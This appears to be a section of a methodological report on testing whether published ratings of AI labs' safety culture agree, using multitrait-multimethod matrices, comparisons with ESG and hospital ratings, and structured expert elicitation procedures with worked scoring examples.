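Peers' ratings of intelligence matched the objective measure of effort just as well as they matched the objective measure of intelligence, even though the validity values of .46 and .40 look respectable on their own. The two peer ratings also correlated at .66, while the two objective measures correlated at only .10. Peers seem to have thought of some people as generally impressive and rated them highly on both traits.

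In most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske found, the method influenced the scores more than the quality being measured did. In one study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A rating can therefore still be useful if its matrix fails, but researchers need to check whether it measures the quality it is named after.

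### Five labs, two qualities and two ratings

The same approach works for lab ratings if each rater counts as a method. The two qualities here are governance and risk assessment, which both ratings cover in some form. The Index's grades are from July 2026, and SaferAI's scores are from its study of twelve companies. The ranks are in brackets.

| Lab | Index: governance | Index: risk assessment | SaferAI: governance | SaferAI: risk identification |
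|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (1) | C+ (2) | 49% (1) | 26% (2) |
| OpenAI | C (2) | C+ (2) | 35% (2) | 32% (1) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (3) | C+ (2) | 11% (5) | 22% (4.5) |
| Meta | D+ (4) | D+ (4) | 15% (4) | 23% (3) |
| xAI | F (5) | D− (5) | 16% (3) | 22% (4.5) |

Tied labs share the average of the ranks they occupy. The short formula for Spearman's correlation is inexact when there are ties, so the calculation needs a few more steps. Subtract the average rank, 3, from every rank. For risk, this gives −1, −1, −1, 1 and 2 for the Index, and −1, −2, 1.5, 0 and 1.5 for SaferAI. Multiply the two numbers for each lab and add up the products, which gives 4.5. Then divide by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

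ρ = 4.5 / √(8 × 9.5) ≈ 0.52.

Repeating this for every pair of columns gives the matrix. The validity values are again in bold.

| | Index: governance | Index: risk assessment | SaferAI: governance | SaferAI: risk identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index: governance | (unknown) | | | |
| Index: risk assessment | 0.89 | (unknown) | | |
| SaferAI: governance | **0.60** | 0.22 | (unknown) | |
| SaferAI: risk identification | 0.72 | **0.52** | 0.72 | (unknown) |

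The matrix fails every condition that it can test. With only five labs, neither validity value (0.60 or 0.52) can be distinguished from chance. Both are below 0.72, the correlation between the Index's governance grades and SaferAI's scores for risk identification. The Index's governance grades therefore match SaferAI's scores for a different quality better than they match its scores for governance. Both validity values are also below the correlations between the two qualities within each rating, 0.89 and 0.72. The condition about patterns can't be tested here because it needs at least three qualities and the matrix has only two.

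Five labs can only illustrate the method. Campbell and Fiske thought chance appreciably affected even their own matrix of personality ratings, which covered 124 people. Marsh et al. have since extended the method with latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the qualities would correlate if the measures contained no noise. Five labs are far too few to estimate these.

### Why the two governance columns disagree

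Google DeepMind ranks third of the five on governance in the Index and last in SaferAI's study, partly because the two raters assess different things. The Index's governance domain focuses on legal structure and whistleblowing, and SaferAI's on who controls decisions about risk. The Future of Life Institute does say it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. But the institute's indicator on risk governance belongs to its safety frameworks domain, so this weakness may not have affected the governance grade.

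The two risk columns differ in a similar way. The Index's reviewers look at the tests a lab has run on its current models, and they found "gaping holes" in xAI's. SaferAI's scorers look at how a framework describes the search for risks. xAI's framework sets out concrete ways a threat could develop, and only Meta scored higher on that criterion. xAI could therefore deserve both its D− from the Index and its tie with Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study.

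This weakens the test, because the values in bold compare qualities whose names match more closely than their definitions. But it doesn't explain why the Index's own domains agree so closely. Among these five labs, no lab has a better published letter grade in any of the six domains than a lab ranked above it overall. Anthropic is always first or tied for first, and xAI is always last or tied for last. By contrast, SaferAI's four groups of criteria give four different orders. Meta, for example, comes second on risk analysis and fourth on risk treatment.

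Each rating covers more than these five labs, so an evaluator can use a larger sample to check how closely its category scores agree. Scores for governance and risk assessment correlate at 0.87 across all nine labs in the Index, but scores for governance and risk identification correlate at only 0.34 across all twelve companies in SaferAI's study. In that study, for example, G42 ranks second on governance but sixth on risk identification, and Microsoft ranks fourth on governance but joint last on risk identification.

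A halo effect could explain the Index's higher figure, because an Index reviewer may grade several domains, whereas SaferAI had different people make the first scorings of governance and risk identification. Unequal disclosure could also explain it, because four of the Index's nine labs publish so little that reviewers had reason to mark them down in every domain. Or good labs may just be good at most things. SaferAI's low figure doesn't prove that its scoring was careful, since random errors would lower it too.

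### How easily the result changes

The Index's letter grades don't show its full ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a C+ for risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads the domain. Putting OpenAI first and leaving the other two tied raises the correlation with SaferAI's risk scores from 0.52 to 0.71. The correlation would be 0.82 if the unpublished averages put Anthropic second, and 0.56 if they put Google DeepMind second. The matrix still fails in all three cases, because the governance values don't change and the Index's grades in the two domains correlate more closely with each other than its risk grades do with SaferAI's scores.

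The dates don't match either. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, while the July 2026 grades rest on evidence gathered up to June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition is closer in time, and it gives somewhat different results:

| Correlation | July 2026 grades | December 2025 grades |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, Index and SaferAI | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Risk, Index and SaferAI | 0.52 | 0.73 |
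| Index governance and SaferAI risk | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Index risk and SaferAI governance | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Governance and risk within the Index | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Governance and risk within SaferAI | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With the earlier grades, both validity values are only slightly higher than the correlations between different qualities across raters. The ratings would therefore have passed this condition if an evaluator had run the test in January, but failed it in August. The close agreement within the Index appears in both editions, so it is the more dependable finding.

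One company's score can affect the correlation as much as the choice of edition. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 11 percent for governance, Meta 15 and xAI 16. If Google DeepMind had scored 17, the correlation between the two governance columns would be 0.90 instead of 0.60.

### What a correlation of 0.9 hides

The overall scores seem to agree much more closely than the scores for separate qualities. Both ratings rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, and differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta. But the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.5 without Anthropic and OpenAI. With the December 2025 scores, it is 0.7 for all five labs and −0.5 without those two.

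Three labs can be ranked in only six ways, so correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 mean little on their own. Five labs make ten pairs, seven of which include Anthropic or OpenAI. The two ratings order the labs the same way in all seven, whichever edition is used. Of the other three pairs, they agree on two with the July 2026 scores and on one with the December 2025 scores. Both ratings therefore put the same two labs on top, but the evidence shows very little about whether they can distinguish the other three.

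An instrument could correlate highly with the Index without measuring safety culture. If it ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, as the Index does, and ordered the other three labs at random, its correlation with the Index would average 0.8 and never fall below 0.6. Anyone who follows AI news could produce such a ranking. The evaluator should therefore report the correlation with and without the top two labs, and list the pairs of labs on which the instrument and the Index disagree.

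Removing the leading labs isn't a perfectly fair test. Measures agree less when the cases are more alike, and the remaining labs are more alike than the full group, so a lower correlation is to be expected even from two good measures. But an instrument meant to help a regulator or an investor decide which labs to worry about has to work among the weaker ones.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

SaferAI gives Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, while the Index and AI Lab Watch both rate Google DeepMind above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to SaferAI's focus on written commitments. Meta's framework commits more clearly to risk modelling and to monitoring its systems after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also consider research output and companies' published reports on their models.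 Stelling and colleagues conclude that the assessments "complement rather than contradict each other".

The explanation is reasonable and fits what the raters say they do. There is also less to explain than there seems to be, because the two companies' overall scores differ by only one point. Meta leads on three of SaferAI's four groups of criteria, and Google DeepMind leads on the fourth, risk treatment, by 27 percent to 20 percent. Four more points on governance would have brought Google DeepMind level with Meta overall.

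The Index provides a partial test of the explanation, because its safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators. If Google DeepMind does better than Meta elsewhere only because other raters look beyond the framework, its advantage should disappear in that domain. But the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition still gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed to a C for Google DeepMind and a C− for Meta, after Meta published a fuller framework.

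So some of the disagreement probably comes from how people judged the documents, and not only from which evidence they considered. The Index's reviewers may have weighted the criteria differently or been less bothered by cautious wording. They may also have judged Google DeepMind's framework more leniently because they admire the company's research. Blind rescoring of the two frameworks would help decide between these explanations.

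### Ratings in fields with more data

Researchers have studied the same problem in fields that rate hundreds or thousands of organisations, the closest of which is environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average correlation was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance scores, which cover the subject nearest to safety culture.

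Berg and colleagues also worked out why the ratings differed. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices, and averaged each agency's indicators within each category. From these averages they estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | What it means | Share |
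|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies judge the same subject with different indicators, such as staff turnover or labour lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another leaves out | 38% |
| Weight | Agencies disagree about how much each subject matters | 6% |

If lab ratings are similar, an evaluator wastes time by changing the weights to reconcile two of them. It would be better to compare how each rater judged the same subject, such as the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta.

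Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, which explained 15 percent of the variation in category scores after they accounted for the company and category being scored. They suggest that the way agencies organise their work may be partly responsible, which is another reason to have different people score different qualities.

Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, correlate at 99 percent. Berg and colleagues attribute this to a clear definition of creditworthiness, the probability that a borrower will default, and to financial reporting rules that have matured over a century. Borrowers also sometimes default, so an agency can find out that it was wrong. AI labs have no agreed definition of safety culture, few common reporting rules and no record of catastrophes to check ratings against.

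*Do ratings of firms converge?* (Chatterji, Durand and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of corporate social responsibility ratings, reached similar conclusions. It found that raters disagreed substantially, both because they chose different things to measure and because they measured the same things inconsistently. Berg and colleagues say the level of agreement was in line with their own results. Chatterji and colleagues had only a small part of the agencies' underlying indicators, so they couldn't say how much each cause contributed.

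Ratings of American hospitals agree even less. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a comparison by Austin and colleagues of four national systems: U.S. News, HealthGrades, Leapfrog and Consumer Reports. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated as high performers, only 85 got that label from two systems, three from three, and none from all four. U.S. News and Consumer Reports had no top hospitals in common. Each system also tended to favour a different kind of hospital, with major teaching hospitals doing well in U.S. News and small hospitals in Consumer Reports.

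These figures exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The systems had different rules about which hospitals were eligible, and a list of 100 winners can include only a fraction of the hospitals on a list of several hundred. Two systems could also agree fairly well across all hospitals and still pick different top hospitals. But the systems also had different aims. A hospital with excellent heart surgeons may have a poor record on infections, and a patient could reasonably want to know about both.

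More disclosure may not help raters agree. According to *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, companies that disclosed more about their ESG performance got more divergent ratings, and ratings also diverged more after governments made disclosure compulsory. If this holds for AI, better disclosure by Chinese labs could make their ratings more accurate but also more divergent, because raters would have more information to interpret.

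A correlation of 0.9 between the Index and SaferAI is suspiciously high compared with these fields. No pair of ESG ratings got above 0.71. The small number of labs, the two obvious leaders and the evidence the raters share are more plausible reasons for the high correlation than greater skill. The raters of AI labs have had only a few years to practise, so they are unlikely to be much better at their work than the ESG agencies.

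### Error, or different qualities

When two ratings disagree, an evaluator can treat the difference as error or as a sign that the raters measured different things. If the difference is error, averaging should help. Suppose *k* ratings of one quality correlate with one another at *r*, and their errors are independent. The reliability of their average is then

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For six ESG ratings with an average correlation of 0.54, this gives 0.88, which would make the average quite a good measure. This view has some support, as Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores contain a signal despite the noise, especially about the relationship with stock returns.

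Averaging the raters' scores doesn't remove errors they share, such as being too impressed by the same reputation. And if the raters measured different things, the average may not measure any one of them well. A lab with an excellent framework and careless testing would get a middling score, which would mislead a reader interested in either.

An evaluator can find out why ratings disagree by removing the differences between them one at a time. The evaluator gives two groups of graders the same question, evidence and scale, and has them work separately. If they now agree, the original ratings disagreed because they measured different things. If they still disagree, the judgement itself is unreliable, and more graders or a clearer scale is needed. Ratings of Google DeepMind's and Meta's safety frameworks come close to this test, and they disagreed even though they used the same indicators.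 There is too little evidence on labs as a whole to tell which explanation matters more. ESG research suggests that both matter, and that ratings of the same subject can still define it differently, as when one uses staff turnover and another uses labour lawsuits.

Forcing ratings to agree would be a mistake. Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, which companies could then manipulate. An official grading scheme for labs would have the same weakness, and evaluators would no longer have disagreements to learn from.

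### Adding a culture instrument to the matrix

A culture instrument is added to the matrix as another method, with its own row and column for each quality. The staff survey and the outside graders both have to measure a second quality as well, because the instrument can't be tested on safety culture alone.

Campbell and Fiske advise choosing qualities that should be unrelated. For an AI lab, product quality would be a good choice to pair with reporting culture. There is no obvious reason for a lab with popular models to treat safety objections better, but people who admire a lab may well rate it highly on both. The survey would ask staff how safe it is to raise a concern and how good the lab's products are. The outside graders would answer the same two questions, using the regraded evidence on reporting culture and independent reviews of the products.

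The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Correlation | Instrument works | Reputation explains the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Culture: survey and graders | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Products: survey and graders | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Culture and products, both from the survey | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Culture and products, both from the graders | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Culture from the survey, products from the graders | 0.15 | 0.60 |
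| Products from the survey, culture from the graders | 0.20 | 0.65 |

The correlation between the survey's culture scores and the graders' culture scores is the same in both columns, so an evaluator who calculated only that correlation couldn't tell the two cases apart. In the middle column, the two sets of culture scores match each other much better than either matches any product score. In the last column, the graders' product scores predict the survey's culture scores just as well as the graders' culture scores do. The survey may still contain some information about culture in that case, but these correlations don't show that it does.

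The methods also need to be as independent as possible. Campbell and Fiske's matrix of personality ratings shows why. Trainee psychologists rated themselves and their teammates, and professional staff then rated the trainees after seeing the teammates' ratings. For assertiveness, the staff's ratings correlated at .71 with the teammates' ratings, but the teammates' ratings correlated at only .46 with self-ratings. Campbell and Fiske thought that seeing the teammates' ratings had little influence on the staff, and the two groups may also have agreed more because both judged from the outside and pooled several opinions. Still, they put the most weight on the comparison between teammates' ratings and self-ratings, because those were clearly separate. For the same reason, outside graders should finish rating a lab before they see any survey results.

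If the survey and the graders don't agree about culture at all, Campbell and Fiske's reasoning suggests that neither may measure culture, only one of them may, or culture may not be a single quality. The last is a real possibility at a large lab, where the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities may welcome objections while the team that ships products discourages them. The evaluator should look at separate parts of culture, such as reporting concerns and learning from incidents, before abandoning the survey.

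Passing the test with one other quality wouldn't rule out every rival explanation. A survey whose scores are clearly distinct from ratings of product quality might still measure satisfaction with pay, or how much a lab tells the public. Each of these needs its own rows in the matrix, and the one that seems most likely to be mistaken for culture should be added first.

Nine labs are too few for any of these patterns to be convincing, but each lab contains many teams. If a survey and separately scored interviews covered ten teams at each lab, the evaluator would have 90 cases. Subtracting each lab's average from its teams' scores would remove the effect of the lab's general reputation and leave only differences between its teams. Outside graders can't see individual teams, so this matrix would test the survey against the interviews, not against a published rating. It would still show whether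 two methods can agree about safety culture for reasons other than the lab's reputation.

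## Collecting fresh expert judgements with a structured procedure

None of the published ratings gives a separate expert judgement of each lab's safety culture. An evaluator who collects new judgements can ask about culture alone, decide what evidence the experts see, and choose experts who have no ties to the labs and who disagree with one another about AI risk.

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, testing and combining experts' judgements. Organisations use it when data are missing and a decision can't wait. It tries to limit the problems that would make a quick average of ten specialists' emailed replies easy to attack. The specialists might read the question differently, follow whoever they most respect, or sound far more certain than they should. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020)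 reports that scientists relied on one version of the procedure during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

### Delphi

In a Delphi study, the organiser sends each expert the questions, collects their answers privately, and returns an anonymous summary. The experts, who never meet, then revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the organiser combines the final answers, often by giving each expert equal weight.

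Anonymity in a Delphi study stops a famous or forceful person from dominating. It also limits what experts can learn from one another, because nobody can question a colleague who claims to know that a lab ignored a warning. Delphi does little to reduce overconfidence unless the organiser words the questions carefully and trains the experts. O'Hagan (2019) recounts in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that the European Food Safety Authority's first attempt to collect probabilities through a Delphi study failed. The experts had received detailed instructions by email, but their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood them.

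### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield framework (SHELF) relies on a meeting with an experienced facilitator. O'Hagan used it in 2014 to help the UK Department of Health plan its workforce. Five experts estimated how many long-term illnesses people aged 85 and over would have in 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice question and a dossier of evidence, and started on the real question at 14:15. The steps are:

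1. The group agrees on an exact definition of the quantity.
2. Each expert privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator asks what they would think if someone reported a value just outside that range. An expert who wouldn't suspect a mistake should widen the range.
3. Each expert gives a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and then quartiles, which split the possibilities into four equally likely parts.
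4. The facilitator reveals all the answers, and the experts discuss why they differ.
5. The group agrees on one probability distribution. Since its members may still disagree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.

Asking experts for their lowest and highest plausible values first reduces overconfidence, because experts who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. Private answers and a good facilitator help stop a few people from dominating the discussion, and O'Hagan advises against inviting anyone who would defer to another participant. But the "consensus" may still be a compromise that nobody believes. AI safety is also a small field, so an expert might soften criticism of a lab in front of people who work with that lab.

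### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It adds a discussion to Delphi but doesn't seek a consensus. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) recommends 10 to 20 participants with varied backgrounds, who can do everything remotely.

Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies in their range. The analyst then converts the ranges to a common level of confidence. With lowest value *L*, best estimate *B*, highest value *U*, stated confidence *C* and target confidence *S*, the new limits are

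lower = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper = B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose an expert estimates that 65 percent of a lab's engineers would call it safe to raise concerns, and is 60 percent confident that the true figure is between 40 and 80. At 80 percent confidence, the range widens to about 32 to 85. The experts see everyone's ranges under codenames, discuss the reasons for them, and answer again in private. The analyst averages the second answers.

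The discussion can make a large difference. In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave an estimate of 0.5 or lower, but the remaining estimate raised the group's average to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones and that discussion helped clear up ambiguous wording.

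### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts usually answer without discussing the questions with each other. Each expert answers the real questions and also some seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For every question, the expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. The analyst scores the experts on the seed questions and gives those who did well more weight on the real ones.

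The table compares the four procedures.

| Procedure | Dominant voices | Overconfidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts stay anonymous and apart | Depends on the wording and training | Experts revise after seeing a summary, and the organiser combines the rest |
| SHELF | Private first answers, then a facilitator manages the discussion | Experts start with the extremes, and the facilitator challenges them | Experts discuss it and agree on one distribution |
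| IDEA | Both sets of answers are private | Experts start with the extremes and say how sure they are | Experts discuss it, and the analyst averages the second answers |
| Classical model | Experts don't interact | Seed questions reveal it, and overconfident experts lose weight | The analyst takes a weighted average |

Nobody can say which procedure is most accurate. O'Hagan explains that a proper test would need many real experts, assigned at random to different procedures, and questions whose answers later became known. For safety culture, IDEA with seed questions added is probably the best choice, because experts on AI labs live on several continents, some will speak more freely under a codename, and the evaluator needs to see where they disagree. An evaluator who saw only a consensus might not learn that half the panel thinks a lab is excellent and half thinks it is dangerous.

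### Questions that have answers

Experts can't usefully estimate "good safety culture", because two people who agreed on every fact about a lab might still rate it differently. A question should specify something countable in principle, with a date, a population and a unit.

| Vague question | Answerable version | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do staff feel able to speak up? | If all of Lab A's technical staff answered an anonymous survey in March 2027, what percentage would agree with "I can raise safety concerns without fear"? | Frightened staff might agree anyway |
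| Does safety take priority over speed? | What is the chance that Lab A delays its next major release by a week or more because of an unresolved safety problem? | A careful lab may find problems too early to need a delay |
| Do managers listen? | Of the next 20 written safety objections from Lab A's engineers, how many will get a written reply within 30 days? | A reply can be empty |
| Do staff know the rules? | Of 100 engineers chosen at random, how many could name someone with the power to stop a release? | Knowing the name isn't the same as trusting the person |

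The question about the staff survey is the most useful because the evaluator can compare the experts' estimates directly with what staff say. It should ask what the survey would show, not how many staff truly feel safe, because an expert who thinks fear distorts the answers would give different numbers for the two.

The evaluator should ask about delays per release, not per year. Suppose two labs each have a 10 percent chance of delaying any given release on safety grounds. The lab with two releases a year has a 19 percent chance of at least one delay, and the lab with six has a 47 percent chance, so an annual question would make the busier lab look more cautious. The evaluator also needs a way to find out whether a release was delayed on safety grounds, because a lab may never announce a delay or may give another reason for it.

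The evaluator should not ask the experts whether 60 percent agreement is good enough, because that is a value judgement. Hemming and colleagues also advise having at least two specialists from outside the panel check the draft questions for ambiguity.

The guide suggests asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, and its timetable for remote studies is based on at most 20 to 30. Two questions about each of nine labs plus ten seed questions make 28. An evaluator who wants to ask all four questions about every lab will need several panels or several weeks. Preparation takes from two weeks to four months, and the elicitation takes another two to six weeks.

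### Seed questions about labs and similar organisations

Good seed questions need the same sort of knowledge as the real questions and have the same format. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) say in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* that they shouldn't be easy to guess or so obscure that nobody could form a view. The table gives five possible seed questions, with answers from studies and ratings of labs and other organisations.

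| Seed question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of the American nuclear workers invited to a 2010 safety culture survey responded? | 48 | Willingness to answer |
| On a scale of 1 to 7, how strongly did they agree that raising nuclear safety concerns was their own responsibility? | 6.54 | How staff answer questions about themselves |
| Auditors paid by factories in Gujarat reported that 7 percent of plants broke a pollution limit. What percentage really did? | 59 | The gap between reports and practice |
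| What percentage of the indicators for their White House commitments did 16 AI companies meet, on average, by the end of 2024? | 53 | Kept promises |
| How many current Anthropic employees did the Index list in July 2026 as having signed the superintelligence statement? | 6 | Willingness to take a public position |

These answers are all public, so they are better for training experts than for scoring them. To score the experts, the evaluator could ask staff at ten comparable organisations, such as a biotechnology company, an aircraft manufacturer and a cloud provider, whether they agree with the survey statement about raising concerns, and keep the results private. Experts would read a short description of each organisation and estimate the percentage of staff who agreed. They have to make nearly the same kind of estimate for the labs.

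A question such as "What score will Meta get in the next AI Safety Index?" would be a bad seed, even though it concerns a lab and has a clear answer. It would give the most weight to experts who are good at predicting the Index, and their culture estimates might then agree with the Index for that reason alone.

We don't know whether skill on seed questions carries over to judging safety culture. Cooke and colleagues have good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others. They shuffled the answers within each panel to create artificial experts, each with answers drawn from several real ones. The real experts differed from one another far more than the artificial ones did, which luck on individual questions can't explain.

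However, that test used only questions with known answers. An expert who knows labs' published policies could do well on a question about the White House commitments and still not know what happens in a launch meeting. The habit of admitting uncertainty seems most likely to carry over, since someone who gives sensibly wide ranges for an aircraft manufacturer will probably do so for a lab. The evaluator can partly check whether skill on one kind of question carries over to another by scoring the questions about documents and the questions about staff separately. If different experts do well on each, the document questions shouldn't affect the weights.

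### Scoring two experts

An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers to each seed question into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into these intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. The table shows results for two invented experts on ten questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
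| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

Seven of the ten answers fell outside Expert B's ranges, when only one should have. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula that turns this into a score. With *N* questions, if *s*ᵢ is the share of answers that fell in interval *i* and *p*ᵢ is the share that should have, the mismatch is

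r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

For the two experts, this gives

A: 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) ≈ 0.89

B: 20 × (0.4 ln 8 + 0.1 ln 0.222 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) ≈ 21.1.

The calibration score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert A's score is about 0.83 and Expert B's is about 0.0001. The distribution is only an approximation with so few questions, and 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions.

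A single answer can change the score a lot. If one more answer had fallen below Expert A's range, making the counts 2, 3, 4 and 1, the score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Ten questions are therefore too few to rank two reasonably good experts, though they are enough to identify one who is as overconfident as B.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the shortest span that covers every expert's numbers and the true answer, if known, and usually extends it by 10 percent at each end. If *w*ᵢ is the share of that span taken up by an expert's interval *i*, the information score for the question is

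Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / wᵢ).

Suppose the span runs from 0 to 100 percent of staff. Expert A answers 40, 60 and 80, and Expert B answers 65, 70 and 75. Their information scores are about 0.56 and 1.77. If these were also their averages over all ten questions, their weights would be

A: 0.83 × 0.56 ≈ 0.46

B: 0.0001 × 1.77 ≈ 0.0002.

Expert B's answers are much more precise, but A gets more than 2,000 times the weight. In practice B would probably get none, because the method gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions.

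O'Hagan doubts that people can judge extreme values such as the 95th percentile well. In a training exercise, some participants gave a journey time that they were 95 percent sure of not exceeding, and others gave one that they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Each group's first answers averaged about 90 minutes. An expert's poor calibration score could therefore come partly from not knowing what 95 percent means in practice. Experts should answer practice questions before the scored ones.

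### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of experts were statistically accurate on seed questions in 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015. Giving all experts the same weight might therefore seem careless.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested performance weighting on the same 33 studies. They calculated weights from 80 percent of each study's seed questions and used the rest to compare the performance-weighted and equally weighted combinations. The performance-weighted combination did better in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the count to 42 of 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges.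 On new questions, the performance-weighted combination was slightly less well calibrated than the equally weighted one (an average score of 0.43 against 0.54).

Other researchers have found weaker evidence for performance weights. Clemen compared the methods in 14 earlier studies by removing one seed question at a time and predicting it from the rest. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found an advantage across 28 studies but no significant difference across 40.

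Colson and Cooke reply that testing by removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 percent chance of landing heads, another gives it 20 percent, and the coin lands on each side equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast should be 50 percent. If the tester removes one tail, the expert who favours heads looks better and gets four times the weight, so the combined forecast for the missing tail drops to 32 percent. This is a flaw in the test, but it doesn't show that performance weights would have won without it.

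Bolger and Rowe have also criticised the classical model. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote much of the evidence for it, but critics can repeat the analysis because the data are public. A more basic problem is that all these comparisons use seed questions, because the answers to the real questions rarely become known.

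How the analyst combines the answers may matter more than how much weight each expert gets. Suppose one expert thinks 10 to 20 percent of a lab's staff would agree with a statement, and another thinks 80 to 90 percent. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 45 to 55 percent, a range that neither expert believes. Averaging their probability distributions keeps both possibilities. When Cooke and colleagues compared point estimates, the typical error from averaging experts' medians was 1.46 times the error from combining their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. Most of the gain therefore came from combining the distributions. IDEA studies usually average the ends of the ranges because it is simple, but an evaluator using IDEA should consider averaging the distributions instead.

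Hemming and colleagues added performance weights to an IDEA study of the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that the weights can help but are not guaranteed to. For a culture measure, they also carry a political risk. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, one version of performance weighting gave the same result as using the best expert alone. A lab with a poor result would ask who that expert was. The evaluator should calculate the result with both equal and performance weights, and decide before the elicitation which will be the main result.

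### Elicitation on AI risk

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with all 50. The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It showed broad support for practices such as outside audits, but the researchers didn't ask which labs followed them.

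Later studies have asked for probabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about pandemics caused by people. The median specialist put the annual risk of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most specialists expected that to happen after 2030, but a model released in April 2025 had already done it. Their expertise evidently didn't make them good judges of AI progress, which is a reason to include seed questions about labs in any elicitation on safety culture.

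Researchers have also used elicitation to estimate the risk of cyberattacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Murray and colleagues that divides an attack into steps, estimates the risk without AI, and uses AI test results to estimate how much AI changes each step. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied the framework to nine types of cyber risk. They ran a Delphi study with human experts and also used language models as simulated experts. The estimates suggested that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets. Simulated experts would be poorly suited to judging culture, because a language model's knowledge of a lab comes mostly from the same public record that the ratings use.

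Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the proper use and limits of expert elicitation for frontier AI remain underexplored. No published study appears to have used it to estimate safety culture at named labs.

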